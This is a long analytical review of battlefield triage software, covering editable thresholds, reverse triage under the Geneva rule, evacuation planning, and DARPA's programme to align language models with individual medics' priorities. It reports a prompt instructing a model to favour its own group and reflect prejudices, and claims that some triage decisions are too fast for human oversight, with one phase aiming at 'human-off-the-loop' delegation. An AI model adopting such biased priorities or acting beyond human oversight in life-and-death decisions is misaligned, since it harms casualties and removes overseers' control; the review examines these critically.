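| Cut hand | 0.15 | 83% | Immediate | Minimal |
| Broken forearm | 0.40 | 81% | Immediate | Delayed |
| Chest wound | 0.55 | 72% | Immediate | Immediate |

With the old threshold, the software put all three men in one category, so it did not help in choosing among them. The edit separates them, but the man with the chest wound is now classed as immediate only because of the hard rule. If the medic types 57 instead of 75, that patient will be classed as delayed. A check that the figure lies between 0 and 100 would not catch the mistake.

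The edit can also remain in place after conditions change. If the unit drives back down to the valley with the same file, the hard rule will no longer flag a soldier with a saturation of 78%, even though he is dangerously short of oxygen. Changing the threshold also does not correct the model's severity score, which uses oxygen saturation too, so thin air may still wrongly raise everyone's score.

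Alnuaimi acknowledges that a faulty file could disrupt triage and calls for checks on uploaded files, a record of versions, and automatic distribution so that every device uses the same version. As a further safeguard, the system could run an edited file on stored cases and list every casualty whose category changes before the medic confirms the edit. The medic would then see if a typing error had moved a casualty with a chest wound to the delayed category.

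### Which scheme specialists would choose

Williams, Caldwell and colleagues, a US Army team, asked a panel of specialists (nine physicians, two nurses and one medic) which schemes and measurements such software should use. Their paper, *Automated Clinical Decision Support for Triage and Monitoring of Military Casualties*, reports a Delphi study, in which a panel answers several rounds of questions and discusses the answers between rounds.

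| Rank | Well-resourced setting | Mass casualties |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | START | Department of Defense |
| 2 | NATO | START |
| 3 | Department of Defense | SALT |
| 4 | Field triage | NATO |
| 5 | SALT | Field triage |

The change in order modestly supports software that can switch schemes, because the panel was small and gave preferences, with no data on patient outcomes. Familiarity may explain part of the result. Seven panellists had used the Department of Defense scheme and six had used START. These were the schemes the most panellists had used, and they also ranked highest for mass casualties.

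The panel agreed strongly on heart rate and oxygen saturation as inputs, and fairly well on the time since a tourniquet was applied. Only two members chose the resources each type of injury requires, although calculating who gains most from a place on a vehicle requires that kind of information. The panel also wanted to keep some checks manual, including "shake and shout", in which the medic shakes the casualty and calls out to check for a response.

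Medics in the field often use no formal triage scheme. *Triage in Action*, a review of military mass-casualty incidents, found that responders had not used coloured tags and five-category algorithms in 93% of cases. They preferred a simple split such as urgent and non-urgent. The committee behind Tactical Combat Casualty Care has since adopted a simpler two-pass method in its 2025 guidelines. A platform with editable files could adopt such a change without a new model. But a menu of five schemes is of little use to a medic who sorts people into two groups, so the software would do better to show those two groups first.

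### Returning soldiers to duty first

Most triage schemes aim to save as many lives as possible. Reverse triage aims instead to restore fighting strength, so carers first treat the lightly wounded who can soon fight again, even if more seriously wounded people have to wait. For example, the rifleman with the cut hand moved ahead of the man with the belly wound when the commander expected an attack.

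Butler (2026) reasons in *Ethical Implications of Military Medicine in Large Scale Combat Operations* that casualties in a war against an equally strong enemy will far exceed the care available, and that winning quickly may be the best way to heal the greatest number. Gross gives the standard historical example in *Caring for Compatriots*, an essay on military medical ethics. In 1942, military physicians gave scarce penicillin to soldiers with gonorrhoea, who could return to duty, before giving it to soldiers with serious wounds who would never fight again. There are few other clear cases. The literature also records the German army's practice in the Second World War and one reported instance in the Falklands.

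*How Would the UK's Healthcare System Cope with War?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes reverse triage as well established but questions how far wider society would tolerate it. An essay on The Cove, an Australian Army website, warns that if soldiers stop trusting medics to treat them, the loss of morale may reduce an army's fighting power by more than reverse triage adds.

That essay, however, uses "reverse triage" to mean limiting care for the people least likely to survive so that others can live, for example by capping the blood that any one casualty may receive. Butler uses "situational triage" to mean returning soldiers to duty first, while Chapman and colleagues use it for triage that accounts for operational constraints. Two allied medics could therefore select the same menu item and expect opposite results. A label such as "fastest return to duty first" would be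 safer.

### Several goals in GuardianTwin

GuardianTwin, the evacuation planner that Chapman and colleagues describe, lets users choose among goals. It uses logic programming, in which a program draws conclusions from facts and if-then rules. One rule selects the type of severity score based on what the medic has recorded.

Users choose a goal and limits on a screen called the Strategy Builder, and the software turns their choices into facts. Rules use these facts to set up an optimization problem, and a separate solver finds the best set of trips. The software stores the solution as new facts, so further rules can compare it with the plans for other goals. In tests, the logic took three to five seconds, fast enough for a planner to try several goals before sending a vehicle.

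The paper tests three goals. Urgency-based triage uses the formula from the previous section, which favours severe injuries and short trips. The situational version uses the same formula but limits the time an aircraft may spend on any leg of the journey. Reverse triage replaces the severity score with a bonus for an early return to duty:

1 + 1 ÷ (1 + time until return to duty) − trip time

On its own, this formula mostly rewards short trips, which a commander might not expect from its name. If all times are in hours, a man who can return to duty in an hour gets a bonus of 0.50, one who needs a day gets 0.04, and one who needs six weeks gets 0.001. The difference between the last two equals less than two and a half minutes of travel, so a man who needs six weeks but is three minutes closer ranks ahead of one who could fight tomorrow. The planner can add a limit so that no one able to return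 within a set time is left behind.

Chapman and colleagues ran 250 invented scenarios, each with 25 casualties. Urgency-based and reverse triage both evacuated more than twice as many people as choosing casualties at random or taking the most severe first. But those two comparison methods also picked each casualty's vehicle and hospital largely at random, so much of the gain may come from sensible routing. The situational plans evacuated fewer people because of the limit on flying time.

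The goals also conflict only partly, at least in these scenarios. With seven vehicles, the reverse-triage plan came "within 66%" of the best urgency total, which presumably means it reached about two thirds of that total. It scored four times as high as the urgency plan on return to duty.

A planner can also require that no one above a chosen severity stays behind. With one to four vehicles, no plan could meet even the loosest version of this requirement, so it was dropped under the system's rules. This is mathematically reasonable because there would otherwise be no plan, but it removes the protection for the worst wounded when vehicles are scarcest. The screen should show the change and prompt someone to accept it.

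The logic records which rules applied and what followed from them in a reasoning trace. A planner can use it to see that a casualty's score came from vital signs alone, or that the system dropped a limit. The trace can't fully explain why one man got the helicopter and another didn't, because the solver evaluates all the trips together outside the logic. Showing the best plan with the two men swapped, along with its lower total, would explain that choice more directly.

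### Switching to crisis rules and back

A goal can also change for a whole hospital or region at once. In the United States, the civilian procedure for this is called crisis standards of care. As supplies run down, hospitals first conserve them and use substitutes while giving nearly the usual care. If that isn't enough, crisis rules allow clinicians to withhold a scarce treatment from some patients so that more survive overall. State authorities usually declare when these rules begin and end. The ventilator rules of 2020 were part of such plans.

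French military doctrine has something close to such a switch for blood. *Revised french military transfusion doctrine for large-scale combat operations* requires staff to decide before a shortage who gets blood when casualties outnumber the available units. Priority goes to people with survivable bleeding that a surgeon can realistically stop in time, and whom a transfusion would help until surgery. If the bleeding continues and no surgeon can stop it in time, the team may reconsider giving that casualty more blood.

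Software can apply such a doctrine by setting conditions for entering and leaving crisis rules and requiring people to approve the change to crisis rules. Suppose an aid station doesn't have enough blood to meet the expected need for the next 12 hours. The software alerts the commander and the senior clinician, and crisis rules take effect only if they confirm. The station returns to normal rules only when it has enough blood for 24 hours. If the two thresholds were the same, the rules could switch back and forth each time staff used or received a unit.

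Blood is only one possible trigger. The U.S. Army's *Why Field Hospitals Collapse in LSCO* (large-scale combat operations) argues that beds, rather than emergency arrivals, determine the pace of a field hospital, and that commanders should see figures on staff endurance as well as supplies. If the software tracks only beds and supplies, commanders can easily overlook staff exhaustion.

Returning to the normal rules needs as much care as switching to the crisis rules. When blood arrives, somebody has to reassess the casualties whom the crisis rules classed as expectant. Restoring the normal rules will not reclassify them if the software keeps their old categories until a medic examines them again.

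### Who may change what

GuardianTwin serves medics at casualty collection points and two kinds of duty officer. Chapman and colleagues don't discuss which of these users may select return to duty as the goal. Existing military doctrine doesn't settle this either, and Hurst and Ray (2024), in *Reassessing reverse triage in future conflict*, find it unclear on when reverse triage would be appropriate or what steps carers should follow.

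The Centre for Military Ethics holds that only a military commander with legal advice, not a medical commander, can decide on grounds of military necessity to keep hospital beds empty for a coming operation. The essay on The Cove recommends that both the medical and command chains endorse ethical guidance before a conflict, so that clinicians don't have to work it out case by case.

Following the same reasoning, a triage system could divide authority like this:

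| Change | Who decides | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Correct an observed fact, such as the number of vehicles | Any medic or headquarters | Not needed |
| Load another approved scheme | Senior medic on site | Not needed, but other teams get a notice |
| Edit a threshold | Senior clinician | Another clinician checks the affected cases |
| Enter or leave crisis rules | Commander and senior clinician | Both confirm |
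| Put return to duty ahead of medical need | Commander, if anyone | Legal adviser and senior clinician |

The second person matters most where an error affects many people and is hard to see. A wrong threshold meets both conditions. A wrong vehicle count also affects everyone, but the medic will notice it when the trucks arrive.

A lone medic at the mountain post may have no second clinician to ask. If the system blocked her edit, every casualty would stay classified as immediate, so it could accept the edit on her own tablet for a few hours and send it for review once the radio works. This exception suits edits to a medical threshold, but it would be much harder to defend for edits about return to duty, which require knowledge of the battle that she probably lacks.

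A commander's authority is also limited. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law's *Medical duties* states that nobody may require medical personnel to give priority to any person or group. If that is right, a medic could refuse to follow the return-to-duty setting even if a commander had approved it.

### The Geneva rule on priority

Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention of 1949, which covers wounded soldiers of every side, provides that "Only urgent medical reasons will authorize priority in the order of treatment". Armed forces repeat the rule in their own manuals. The U.S. Air Force's *Law of War* (2019) lists treatment decisions based on anything other than "medical priority, urgency, or severity of wounds" as an example of a violation. The Canadian Armed Forces' *Wounded And Sick* adds that medics may have to treat an enemy before one of their own.

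A rule such as ReSTART probably passes this test. It may put a delayed casualty ahead of an immediate one, but it does so to save more lives, which is a medical reason. Return to duty is harder to describe as a medical reason. A captured enemy soldier will never return to duty for the army treating him, so GuardianTwin's reverse-triage formula would give him almost no bonus, however badly he was hurt. He could be ranked below a lightly wounded soldier because of the army he belongs to. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that nationality can't justify priority.

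Scholars disagree about reverse triage, which Hurst and Ray call "potentially incongruent" with humanitarian law. Butler agrees that it appears to conflict with that law, but considers it justifiable under the "rule of salvage", which he takes from a 2015 US Defense Health Board report. He also repeats a description of the international rules as a "bundle of contradictions" that leaves some room to consider the mission. *Treating the innocent victims of trolleys and war* goes further and states that mass-casualty rules oblige carers to return their own soldiers to battle before treating people with worse wounds. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Air Force's text, or with Hurst and Ray's finding that doctrine is unclear.

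Gross makes the fullest case for reverse triage. He argues that armies fight to win, and that if too few soldiers return to the line, the army may lose, which is worse for everyone it protects. He accepts that departing from medical need on its face violates the Geneva Conventions. He argues that breaking the rule can sometimes be right, not that reverse triage complies with it. He also limits the claim of military necessity to armies with a just cause, but nearly every army believes it has one, so the limit would restrain few of them in practice.

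The rule seems to allow a narrower use of return to duty. Suppose the man with the belly wound is stable and needs a surgeon, who will not be free for five hours. The medic can stitch the rifleman's hand in ten minutes without delaying anyone's urgent care. Software could support this by considering return to duty only among casualties whose treatment makes no urgent patient wait longer. If the man with the belly wound starts to deteriorate during those ten minutes, the medic has to stop stitching and treat him. An army that wants her to finish the stitches first would have to rely on Gross's argument, and would be asking her to set aside a rule that its own manuals probably require her to follow.

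## Matching the system to a medic's own priorities

Medics can have more than one acceptable triage choice even when they have the same facts and follow the same rules. Suppose a medic is treating a man with a bleeding thigh when she hears shouting behind a building. She can stay until he is stable, or leave him with a tourniquet and look for people who may be worse off. Two experienced medics might choose differently, and their doctrine might allow either choice. One of them will then disagree with software that always gives the same advice.

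In the Moment, a research programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), tries to build software that makes difficult decisions as a particular person would. When DARPA (2022) announced the programme, it gave the example of two seasoned leaders who face the same battlefield scenario and make different decisions. DARPA's *HR0011SB20254-10 Predictive Architectures for Decision-Making (PPADM) Frequently Asked Questions* states the hypothesis that people will be more willing to trust an algorithm with difficult decisions if it is aligned with their priorities. Turek (2024), in *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*, defines trust narrowly, as a person's willingness to delegate a difficult decision to the system.

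According to DARPA (2023), Kitware and Parallax Advanced Research build the decision-making software, CACI runs the evaluation, and a University of Maryland laboratory and the Institute for Defense Analyses handle policy and ethics.

### Measuring what a medic prefers

McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, report the programme's tests with military medics. They measured four attributes:

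- Merit focus is how far someone ranks patients by their moral responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus is how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own unit.
- Personal safety is how far someone puts their own safety first when danger threatens during triage.
- Search or stay is how far someone would rather look for more casualties than treat the ones already found.

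Other studies in the programme used different attributes, such as a preference for saving the most lives, and DARPA says there is no standard set.

To measure an attribute, researchers write short scenarios, called probes, that force a choice. A probe for merit focus might require choosing whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first. *Modeling Human Decision Attributes to Enhance AI Trustworthiness* (Cohn, Bixler and colleagues, 2025) shows a probe for the preference for saving the most lives, in which the medic sees two casualties and picks one of five courses of action. Someone with a strong preference tends to pick the casualty more likely to survive, while someone with a weak preference tends to pick the one in worse condition.

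A few answers give only a rough profile. If a medic favours the blameless casualty in 9 of 12 probes, her true rate could plausibly be from 43% to 95%. With 30 of 40, the range narrows to 59% to 87%. Cohn and colleagues estimated that an accurate profile takes 30 to 50 probes per scenario, but they used about 12 per attribute in one study. In the next, they cut each scenario to six probes to make the scenarios clearer. They first tried to make up for the small number of probes by smoothing each person's answers into a curve. Later they added a calibration group, whose answers show how people with a known level of the attribute respond to each probe. They then estimate a new participant's level as the one that best explains that person's answers.

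### Steering a language model to a profile

The programme's best-documented software uses large language models, which generate text in response to written instructions called prompts. *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) introduces a test set for this software, the Medical Triage Alignment dataset. Its 62 scenarios cover six attributes: protocol focus, fairness, risk aversion, continuing care for current patients, moral desert (close to merit focus) and utilitarianism. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each answer as high or low on an attribute.

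Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, used their open-source tool for comparing such systems to test a scenario in which a car hits a thief and a person who was trying to stop him. With no target priority set, the model chose to treat the thief first because his injuries were more serious. When given a prompt for high moral desert, which tells the model to favour patients who have shown moral merit or are blameless for their injuries, it chose to treat the other person first, citing that person's "moral merit".

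A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so Hu and colleagues combine repeated answers. To align a model to high moral desert, they proceed in three steps:

1. They ask the question five times with the high moral desert prompt. Each answer adds a point to the option chosen.
2. They ask it five times with the low moral desert prompt. Each answer takes a point away from the option chosen.
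3. The option with the most points wins.

In an invented example, the model picks the thief three times and the other person twice under the high prompt, and picks the thief all five times under the low prompt. The thief gets 3 − 5 = −2 points and the other person gets 2 − 0 = 2, so the other person wins, although the model chose the thief in eight of its ten answers. The subtraction cancels whatever both prompts have in common. This makes the attribute easier to express, but in this scenario it also cancels the effect of the thief's worse injuries.

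The subtraction clearly improved the match to the labels. These are the results for Llama 2 13B, a model from 2023, where a correct answer is the one labelled with the target level:

| Method | Correct for high targets | Correct for low targets |
|---|---|---|
| No attribute prompt | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| One answer to the matching prompt | 79.6% | 76.1% |
| Five answers to the matching prompt | 79.5% | 75.8% |
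| Five answers to each prompt, with subtraction | 83.0% | 86.4% |

The dataset is small, with three scenarios for protocol focus. In *DecisionFlow*, an outside group (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported "frequent alignment errors" in the dataset, revised it and expanded it to 200 cases. On the new version, GPT-4o with a simple majority vote was right for 89.0% of high targets but only 49.5% of low ones. The group's method raised accuracy on low targets to 68.0%. If this pattern holds for other models, a medic who scores low on an attribute may get a system that fits her less well. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the figures are better evidence about the methods than about what is possible now.

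A later method separates judging the options from choosing between them. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, have the model score every option on every attribute from 0 to 1. Ordinary arithmetic then picks the option closest to the target profile:

distance = √(sum of (score − target)² over the attributes)

In the earlier thief scenario, treating the thief first might score 0.1 for merit focus and 0.8 for saving the most lives, while treating the other person first might score 0.9 and 0.3. These scores are invented.

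| Medic's target (merit, lives) | Distance to "thief first" | Distance to "other person first" | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.14 | Other person |
| 0.2, 0.9 | 0.14 | 0.92 | Thief |

A medic can inspect the scores and see which one she disagrees with. But the rule penalises an option for exceeding the target. If her target for saving lives is 0.6, an option that scores 0.5 is closer than one that scores 0.9, so the system could reject the plan that saves more people. Adams and colleagues note that developers can substitute a different formula. For an attribute such as lives saved, the formula should probably not penalise higher scores. Adams and colleagues tested the method on moral questions from an internet forum and on ratings of chatbot answers, though Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* describes using the same approach for triage.

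### The alignment score

The alignment score expresses how closely the software's choices match the medic's. Cohn and colleagues calculate it from the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If P is the distribution of the medic's answers, Q is the software's and M is the average of the two, then

divergence = ½ × KL(P, M) + ½ × KL(Q, M)

KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P ÷ M) over the possible answers. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap, so subtracting it from 1 gives a simple score. Here is how that score would work for a medic who favours the blameless casualty in 80% of cases:

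| How often the software favours the blameless casualty | Divergence | 1 − divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 1 |
| 70% | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 0% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Software with the opposite leaning still scores 0.72, so a seemingly high score may reflect a poor match. Comparing distributions can also hide disagreements over individual patients. If the medic favours the blameless casualty in five of ten cases and the software does so in the other five, the score is a perfect 1 even though they disagree on every case. The calibration method partly deals with this because it accounts for which probe each answer belongs to.

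In an early test, Cohn and colleagues compared profiles expressed as single numbers with those expressed as curves. With single numbers, nearly all scores fell between 0.3 and 0.5, even for software designed to match the target perfectly. They used curves from then on.

### Whether a closer match earns more trust

In the first structured test, Cohn and colleagues had 32 military medics, emergency physicians, nurses and paramedics rate decision-makers on two attributes, saving the most lives and preserving quality of life. Alignment did not significantly predict trust for either. In the next study, they made the trade-offs clearer by displaying a standard estimate of injury severity, and alignment predicted trust for saving lives but not for quality of life. When they recalculated the scores with the calibration method, alignment predicted trust for both. Changing the scoring after seeing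 a weak result may correct a real flaw or fit noise, so they needed to repeat the study with new participants.

McVay and colleagues provide something close to one, but with different attributes. They recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division, most of them combat medics, and analysed data from 64. After each participant answered the probes, the researchers chose the target profiles that matched that person most and least closely. The participant then saw decisions by an aligned system, a misaligned one and a baseline with no target, and rated their trust in each.

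Alignment predicted trust only weakly, with a correlation of 0.22 for single attributes and 0.23 for several attributes together. It accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust, based on the squares of these correlations.

Participants also had to choose between the aligned system and the baseline, and 85% of the time they chose the aligned one. This is consistent with a weak correlation, because slight and strong preferences count equally in a forced choice. The odds of preferring the aligned system rose by a factor of 2.75 for each unit of alignment. A medic who would pick it half the time at one level of alignment would pick it 73% of the time at one unit higher. McVay and colleagues don't state how large a unit is compared with the range of scores, so it is hard to tell how much closer the match must be to produce that increase.

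The 85% describes a choice between two machines, and participants could not answer that they would rather decide themselves. Kitware's publications describe the programme's 85% target in two ways. *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action* gives it as the preference for aligned over baseline systems, while *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) gives it as the share of human decisions delegated to AI. McVay and colleagues' result supports only the first. CACI leads the evaluation, but two Kitware researchers co-authored the presentation, so the evaluation is not a fully independent check of Kitware's software.

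### Explanations, and judges who don't know it is AI

Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025), in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, tested whether explanations increase trust. They recruited 263 civilians with no medical training from Reddit and a paid online panel. Each person made four triage choices, then saw a supposed decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a similar case. One group saw explanations, another had to press a button to see them, and a third got none.

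Agreement raised the odds of a higher trust rating by a factor of 1.87. Having no explanation lowered the odds to 0.64 times those in the group with the button, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Smith and colleagues conclude that explanations help most when the person already agrees with the decision, but their figures don't support this. The test for such a combined effect was far from significant, and the estimates point the other way, since the odds without an explanation were 0.64 times as high for people who disagreed and about 0.90 times as high for those who agreed. The study gives fair evidence that people trust a decision-maker more when it agrees with them, but very little evidence about explanations.

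In October 2025, the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) and DARPA ran British trials using the programme's methods at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton, according to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*. The trials covered merit focus, affiliation focus, and the quality and quantity of life. Medics first worked through desktop scenarios that measured their preferences, then through simulated mass-casualty incidents in virtual reality. They reviewed the responses of a lead medic who was either aligned or misaligned with them, and decided whether they would delegate to that medic. The researchers told them only after the exercise that the lead medic was an AI. Dstl published its account in March 2026 without results, and said the analysis will inform further research on human-AI teams.

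Cohn and colleagues also did not tell participants whether they were judging a person or a machine. This lets researchers measure the effect of the decisions themselves, separately from opinions about AI. But a medic in the field will know that she is using software. Smith and colleagues cite one study in which people preferred humans over machines for life-and-death decisions, and another in which people were more willing to delegate to an AI than to a person. Participants' trust in an unnamed medic therefore may not predict how much medics would trust software on a tablet. Asking the medics for a second rating after telling them whether they had judged a person or a machine would help show how much that knowledge matters.

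### From trust to better care

None of these experiments measured whether patients would do better. Dstl expects that they would, because medics who are more confident in delegating could triage and treat larger groups more quickly, with an experienced medic's principles guiding the decisions, and so save lives. Smith and colleagues argue that some decisions must be made within seconds, too fast for human oversight. Both arguments are plausible, but the experiments tested only the first step, whether alignment increases trust.

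DARPA chose decisions on which experts disagree, so there is no answer key. But some of these disagreements are partly about facts. Whether to search for more casualties or stay with the current patient depends on how many casualties are still undiscovered, how fast the patient is bleeding and how long a search takes. A medic who always stays may have a different moral outlook, or she may underestimate how many people have not been found. If she is underestimating, software that copies her preference will repeat the error. Before treating such a disagreement as a difference in values, developers could simulate both choices, as Mills and colleagues did for evacuation order, and show her the expected number of survivors for each.

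It is also unclear whose priorities the software should follow. DARPA points out that novices often face hard decisions when no leader or expert is available, which is a reason to align the system with an expert. But the experiments suggest that people trust systems that choose as they would themselves. A novice may therefore trust the expert's profile least when it differs from her own and she could learn from it. DARPA's *In the Moment* allows for alignment with groups as well as individuals, so a unit could agree on one profile in advance, though it would fit each medic less closely.

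A close match may also make medics less careful. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) distinguishes first-order decisions, such as which path to take, from second-order decisions about how to make that choice, such as whose advice to follow. Trust is second-order because it concerns whether an adviser deserves to be followed. A medic who has already decided to trust the system may stop examining its individual recommendations, and she needs to examine them to know when to override. (A later section covers experiments on automation bias.) A close match also removes a useful check on the medic's own habits. If she tends to stay too long with one patient, a system that shares this tendency won't prompt her to look around, as a system with different priorities would.

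McVay and colleagues ask whether such systems could help decision-makers understand the trade-offs between courses of action and see which alternatives might work better, a use that would keep some of this friction. The software could show what a medic with the opposite profile would do and the downsides of each choice. This would suit decisions that can wait a minute, such as who takes the next place on a truck, but would be of little use under fire.

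### Preferences measured in calm

A medic at a desk may say she would run forward to a casualty, but then stay behind the wall when she is under fire. The programme's position is that a medic's attributes are stable even if her behaviour changes. Cohn and colleagues give the example of a medic who wants to save the most lives. Her priority stays the same as she first treats those with the best odds of survival and then, once enough lives are safe, turns to the most critical.

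The distinction is reasonable, but it can make the claim hard to disprove, because almost any change in behaviour can be described as the same value in a new context. A fair test would be to predict a medic's choices under stress from her calm answers and count how often the predictions were right. McVay and colleagues report that the probes predicted behaviour in a freer virtual-reality scenario, including the order of treatment, evacuation decisions and reactions to a threat. They give no figures for these effects, so the strength of the prediction is unknown. A simulated threat also can't hurt anyone, which matters most when testing how medics weigh personal safety. Smith and colleagues call for trials in military exercises and emergency drills, and Cohn and colleagues leave changes in profiles over time to future work.

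### Preferences that conflict with medical need

Merit focus and affiliation focus raise a different problem, because even an accurate match may be wrong. The Geneva rule allows only urgent medical reasons to decide the order of treatment. A medic with a high affiliation focus would favour a soldier from her own unit over a stranger or a wounded enemy, and software aligned to her would apply that preference to every casualty it ranks. Hu and colleagues' low-fairness prompt instructs the model to favour members of its own group and people of high status, and adds that "your reasoning should reflect your prejudices". Under the subtraction method, even software aligned to high fairness runs this prompt, because the method works by subtracting the prejudiced answers.

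Cohn and colleagues warn that personalisation could amplify individual biases, for example by giving severely disabled patients lower priority when a medic puts great weight on quality of life. They argue that it must stay within limits set by doctrine and ethics, and should complement the standard rules without overriding them. The programme also has ethical and legal advisers.

How well this works depends on how the software applies the limits. Dstl describes the affiliation question as a choice between casualties with comparable injuries. If the software first sorts everyone by medical need and uses the profile only to break ties, affiliation can never move a lightly wounded comrade ahead of a badly wounded stranger. But in the ALIGN example, the model put the thief second even though he had the worse injuries. That test did not set medical need as a limit. Telling the model in a prompt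 to respect medical need would be a weak limit, and a fixed rule outside the model would be safer.

Affiliation is doubtful even as a tie-breaker, since it is not a medical reason. The simplest solution is to measure affiliation and merit but leave them out of the target. A medic could still learn from her results that she tends to favour her own unit, and instructors could use the results in training. The match would be looser and trust perhaps lower, but with a correlation of only 0.22, the loss seems small.

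### Changing a profile during an incident

Developers can already change a profile quickly. Ravichandran and colleagues built ALIGN to let users change the target with one setting. With Adams and colleagues' method, the model scores the options once, and the software can compare those scores with any new target almost immediately. The sampling method has to query the model again, ten times for each question. However, participants in McVay and colleagues' study judged decisions the software had already made and didn't adjust a profile while casualties were arriving, so there is no evidence yet on whether a medic could adjust one well under pressure.

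She should also ask whether the profile itself needs changing. Suppose she normally accepts danger to reach the wounded, and then the unit's only other medic dies. Taking the same risk could now leave everyone without care, so she would want different advice even though her values are the same. If the software can record that she is the last medic, she should enter that and leave the profile alone. If it can't, she can raise the personal-safety target as a workaround, but she or someone else must remember to lower it when another medic arrives.

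When a colleague takes over the tablet and loads her own profile, the order of the casualties may also change, even though nothing about them has changed. Loading a profile is an adjustment, so the software could treat it like an edited threshold and keep using the first medic's profile until the second has seen which casualties would move in the order.

The programme's second phase, which began in April 2025, extends the work to cybersecurity, where defenders trade off keeping data secret, keeping it accurate and keeping systems running. Kitware says this phase aims at "human-off-the-loop" delegation. Kitware has also added a step in which the software predicts how relevant each attribute is to the decision at hand. That could help in triage, where merit may be irrelevant in one case and matter most in the next. McVay and colleagues still list medical uses, including emergency back-up for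 medics and support based on the patient's own priorities, but a cyber-defence trial can't show whether wounded people fare better.

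## What the clinician sees and how an output is changed

A medic rarely changes a threshold or a profile, but during an incident she may see a new recommendation every minute. The screen's design affects whether she notices each one, whether she can judge it, and how quickly she can replace it with her own decision.

### Findings alone or a recommendation too

A triage screen can show findings with or without a recommendation. The findings might be: pulse 108 and rising, blood pressure last taken forty minutes ago, back not examined. The recommendation might be "delayed". If the screen shows only findings, the medic has to draw the conclusion herself, so she can't simply accept a wrong recommendation. But this takes attention, and she has little to spare.

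In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs for the emergency treatment of injured children. Of the 19 physicians they first surveyed, 17 wanted the software to recommend a treatment. In later interviews, one physician asked about a "medium risk" label, "is it recommended, or is it not?"

The experiment took place online with 35 clinicians from six US hospital systems, 20 from surgery, ten from emergency medicine and five from critical care. Each went through 12 cases based on real patients. An audio recording of about a minute and a half gave the ambulance crew's report and then the examination findings. Participants had until 30 seconds after the recording ended to choose the treatments the patient needed. The researchers scored two of these choices, blood transfusion and neurosurgery.

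Each participant saw three cases without AI and three with a display that gathered the findings as the voice gave them and marked the abnormal ones. In the other six cases, the same display added a risk prediction and a recommendation for each of the two treatments after the voice finished. The AI was simulated, so the researchers could control its errors. Of the 12 recommendations each participant was due to receive, nine were right and three were wrong. Participants knew the system could make mistakes but not how often.

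The researchers excluded one participant's answers because of technical trouble, which left 816 decisions.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Findings and recommendation, against no AI | 1.80 (1.21–2.70) |
| Findings only, against no AI | 1.26 (0.79–1.98) |
| Findings and recommendation, against findings only | 1.44 (0.96–2.14) |

Only the first difference is statistically significant. Without AI, participants were right about 56% of the time. With findings and recommendations, they were right in 64% of the answers they settled on while the voice was still speaking and 68% of those they settled on afterwards. Neither display slowed them down.

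The experiment is fair evidence that the full display is better than none, but weaker evidence that the recommendation itself helped. In 134 of the 408 decisions with a recommendation, the participant had answered and moved on before it appeared. Correct recommendations prompted participants to correct 15 wrong answers, but another 51 stayed wrong. Participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between correct and incorrect recommendations. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the findings display or from chance. Incorrect recommendations did little visible harm, since only two answers changed from right to wrong after one appeared.

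Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve had ignored them. One emergency physician valued even a wrong recommendation because it "forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found it "discomfiting" when a recommendation differed from their own decision, and asked whose judgement the system had learned from. A surgical resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency. A setting that hides recommendations would suit the clinicians who ignored them. But if two medics share a queue and only one sees the recommendations, both still need to see the same findings and current order.

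### Before or after the medic's own judgement

A recommendation that appears first can anchor the medic, so that she adjusts too little when her own evidence supports a different category. Software can avoid this by having her enter a category before it shows its own. Mastrianni and colleagues cite research in which this approach led people to accept fewer recommendations, including correct ones, and to find the systems less useful. They also cite an experiment by Swaroop and others in which people without medical expertise chose medications under time pressure. Participants who saw the recommendation first answered faster than those who saw it second, with similar accuracy.

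In an emergency, the software often can't give a recommendation before the clinician forms a judgment. Participants in Mastrianni and colleagues' experiment gave about half of their first answers before hearing any results of the physical examination. A recommendation made that early rests on little information, but if the software waits for more, the recommendation may arrive after the clinician has decided.

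In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 US emergency medical technicians and paramedics about how AI might fit into their work. Fifteen worried that it would add to their workload or distract them, and 11 feared losing professional autonomy. One paramedic said that crews would become "just bodies that move other bodies around". Nearly half of the participants held the basic certificate and had 2.4 years of experience on average. The interviews also concerned mostly hypothetical systems, so they are better evidence of what crews fear than of what would happen.

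Hou and colleagues propose that the software show no prompts in the most urgent cases, offer optional help in moderately urgent ones and make active suggestions only when the pressure is low. This suits an ambulance crew with one patient. In a mass-casualty incident, the most urgent casualty may be someone the medic hasn't noticed and needs a prompt to find. It would be better there to suppress prompts about the casualty the medic is treating and keep urgent alerts about the others.

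### Showing the assumptions

For a soldier with an arm wound and a steady pulse, the screen might show:

"Delayed. Truck at 14:00 with two places. Base rate of serious bleeding 10%. Blood pressure taken at 13:10. Back not examined."

Each item gives the medic something to check. She can correct the number of places or take the blood pressure again. The last item shows that the recommendation leaves out a part of the body that nobody has examined.

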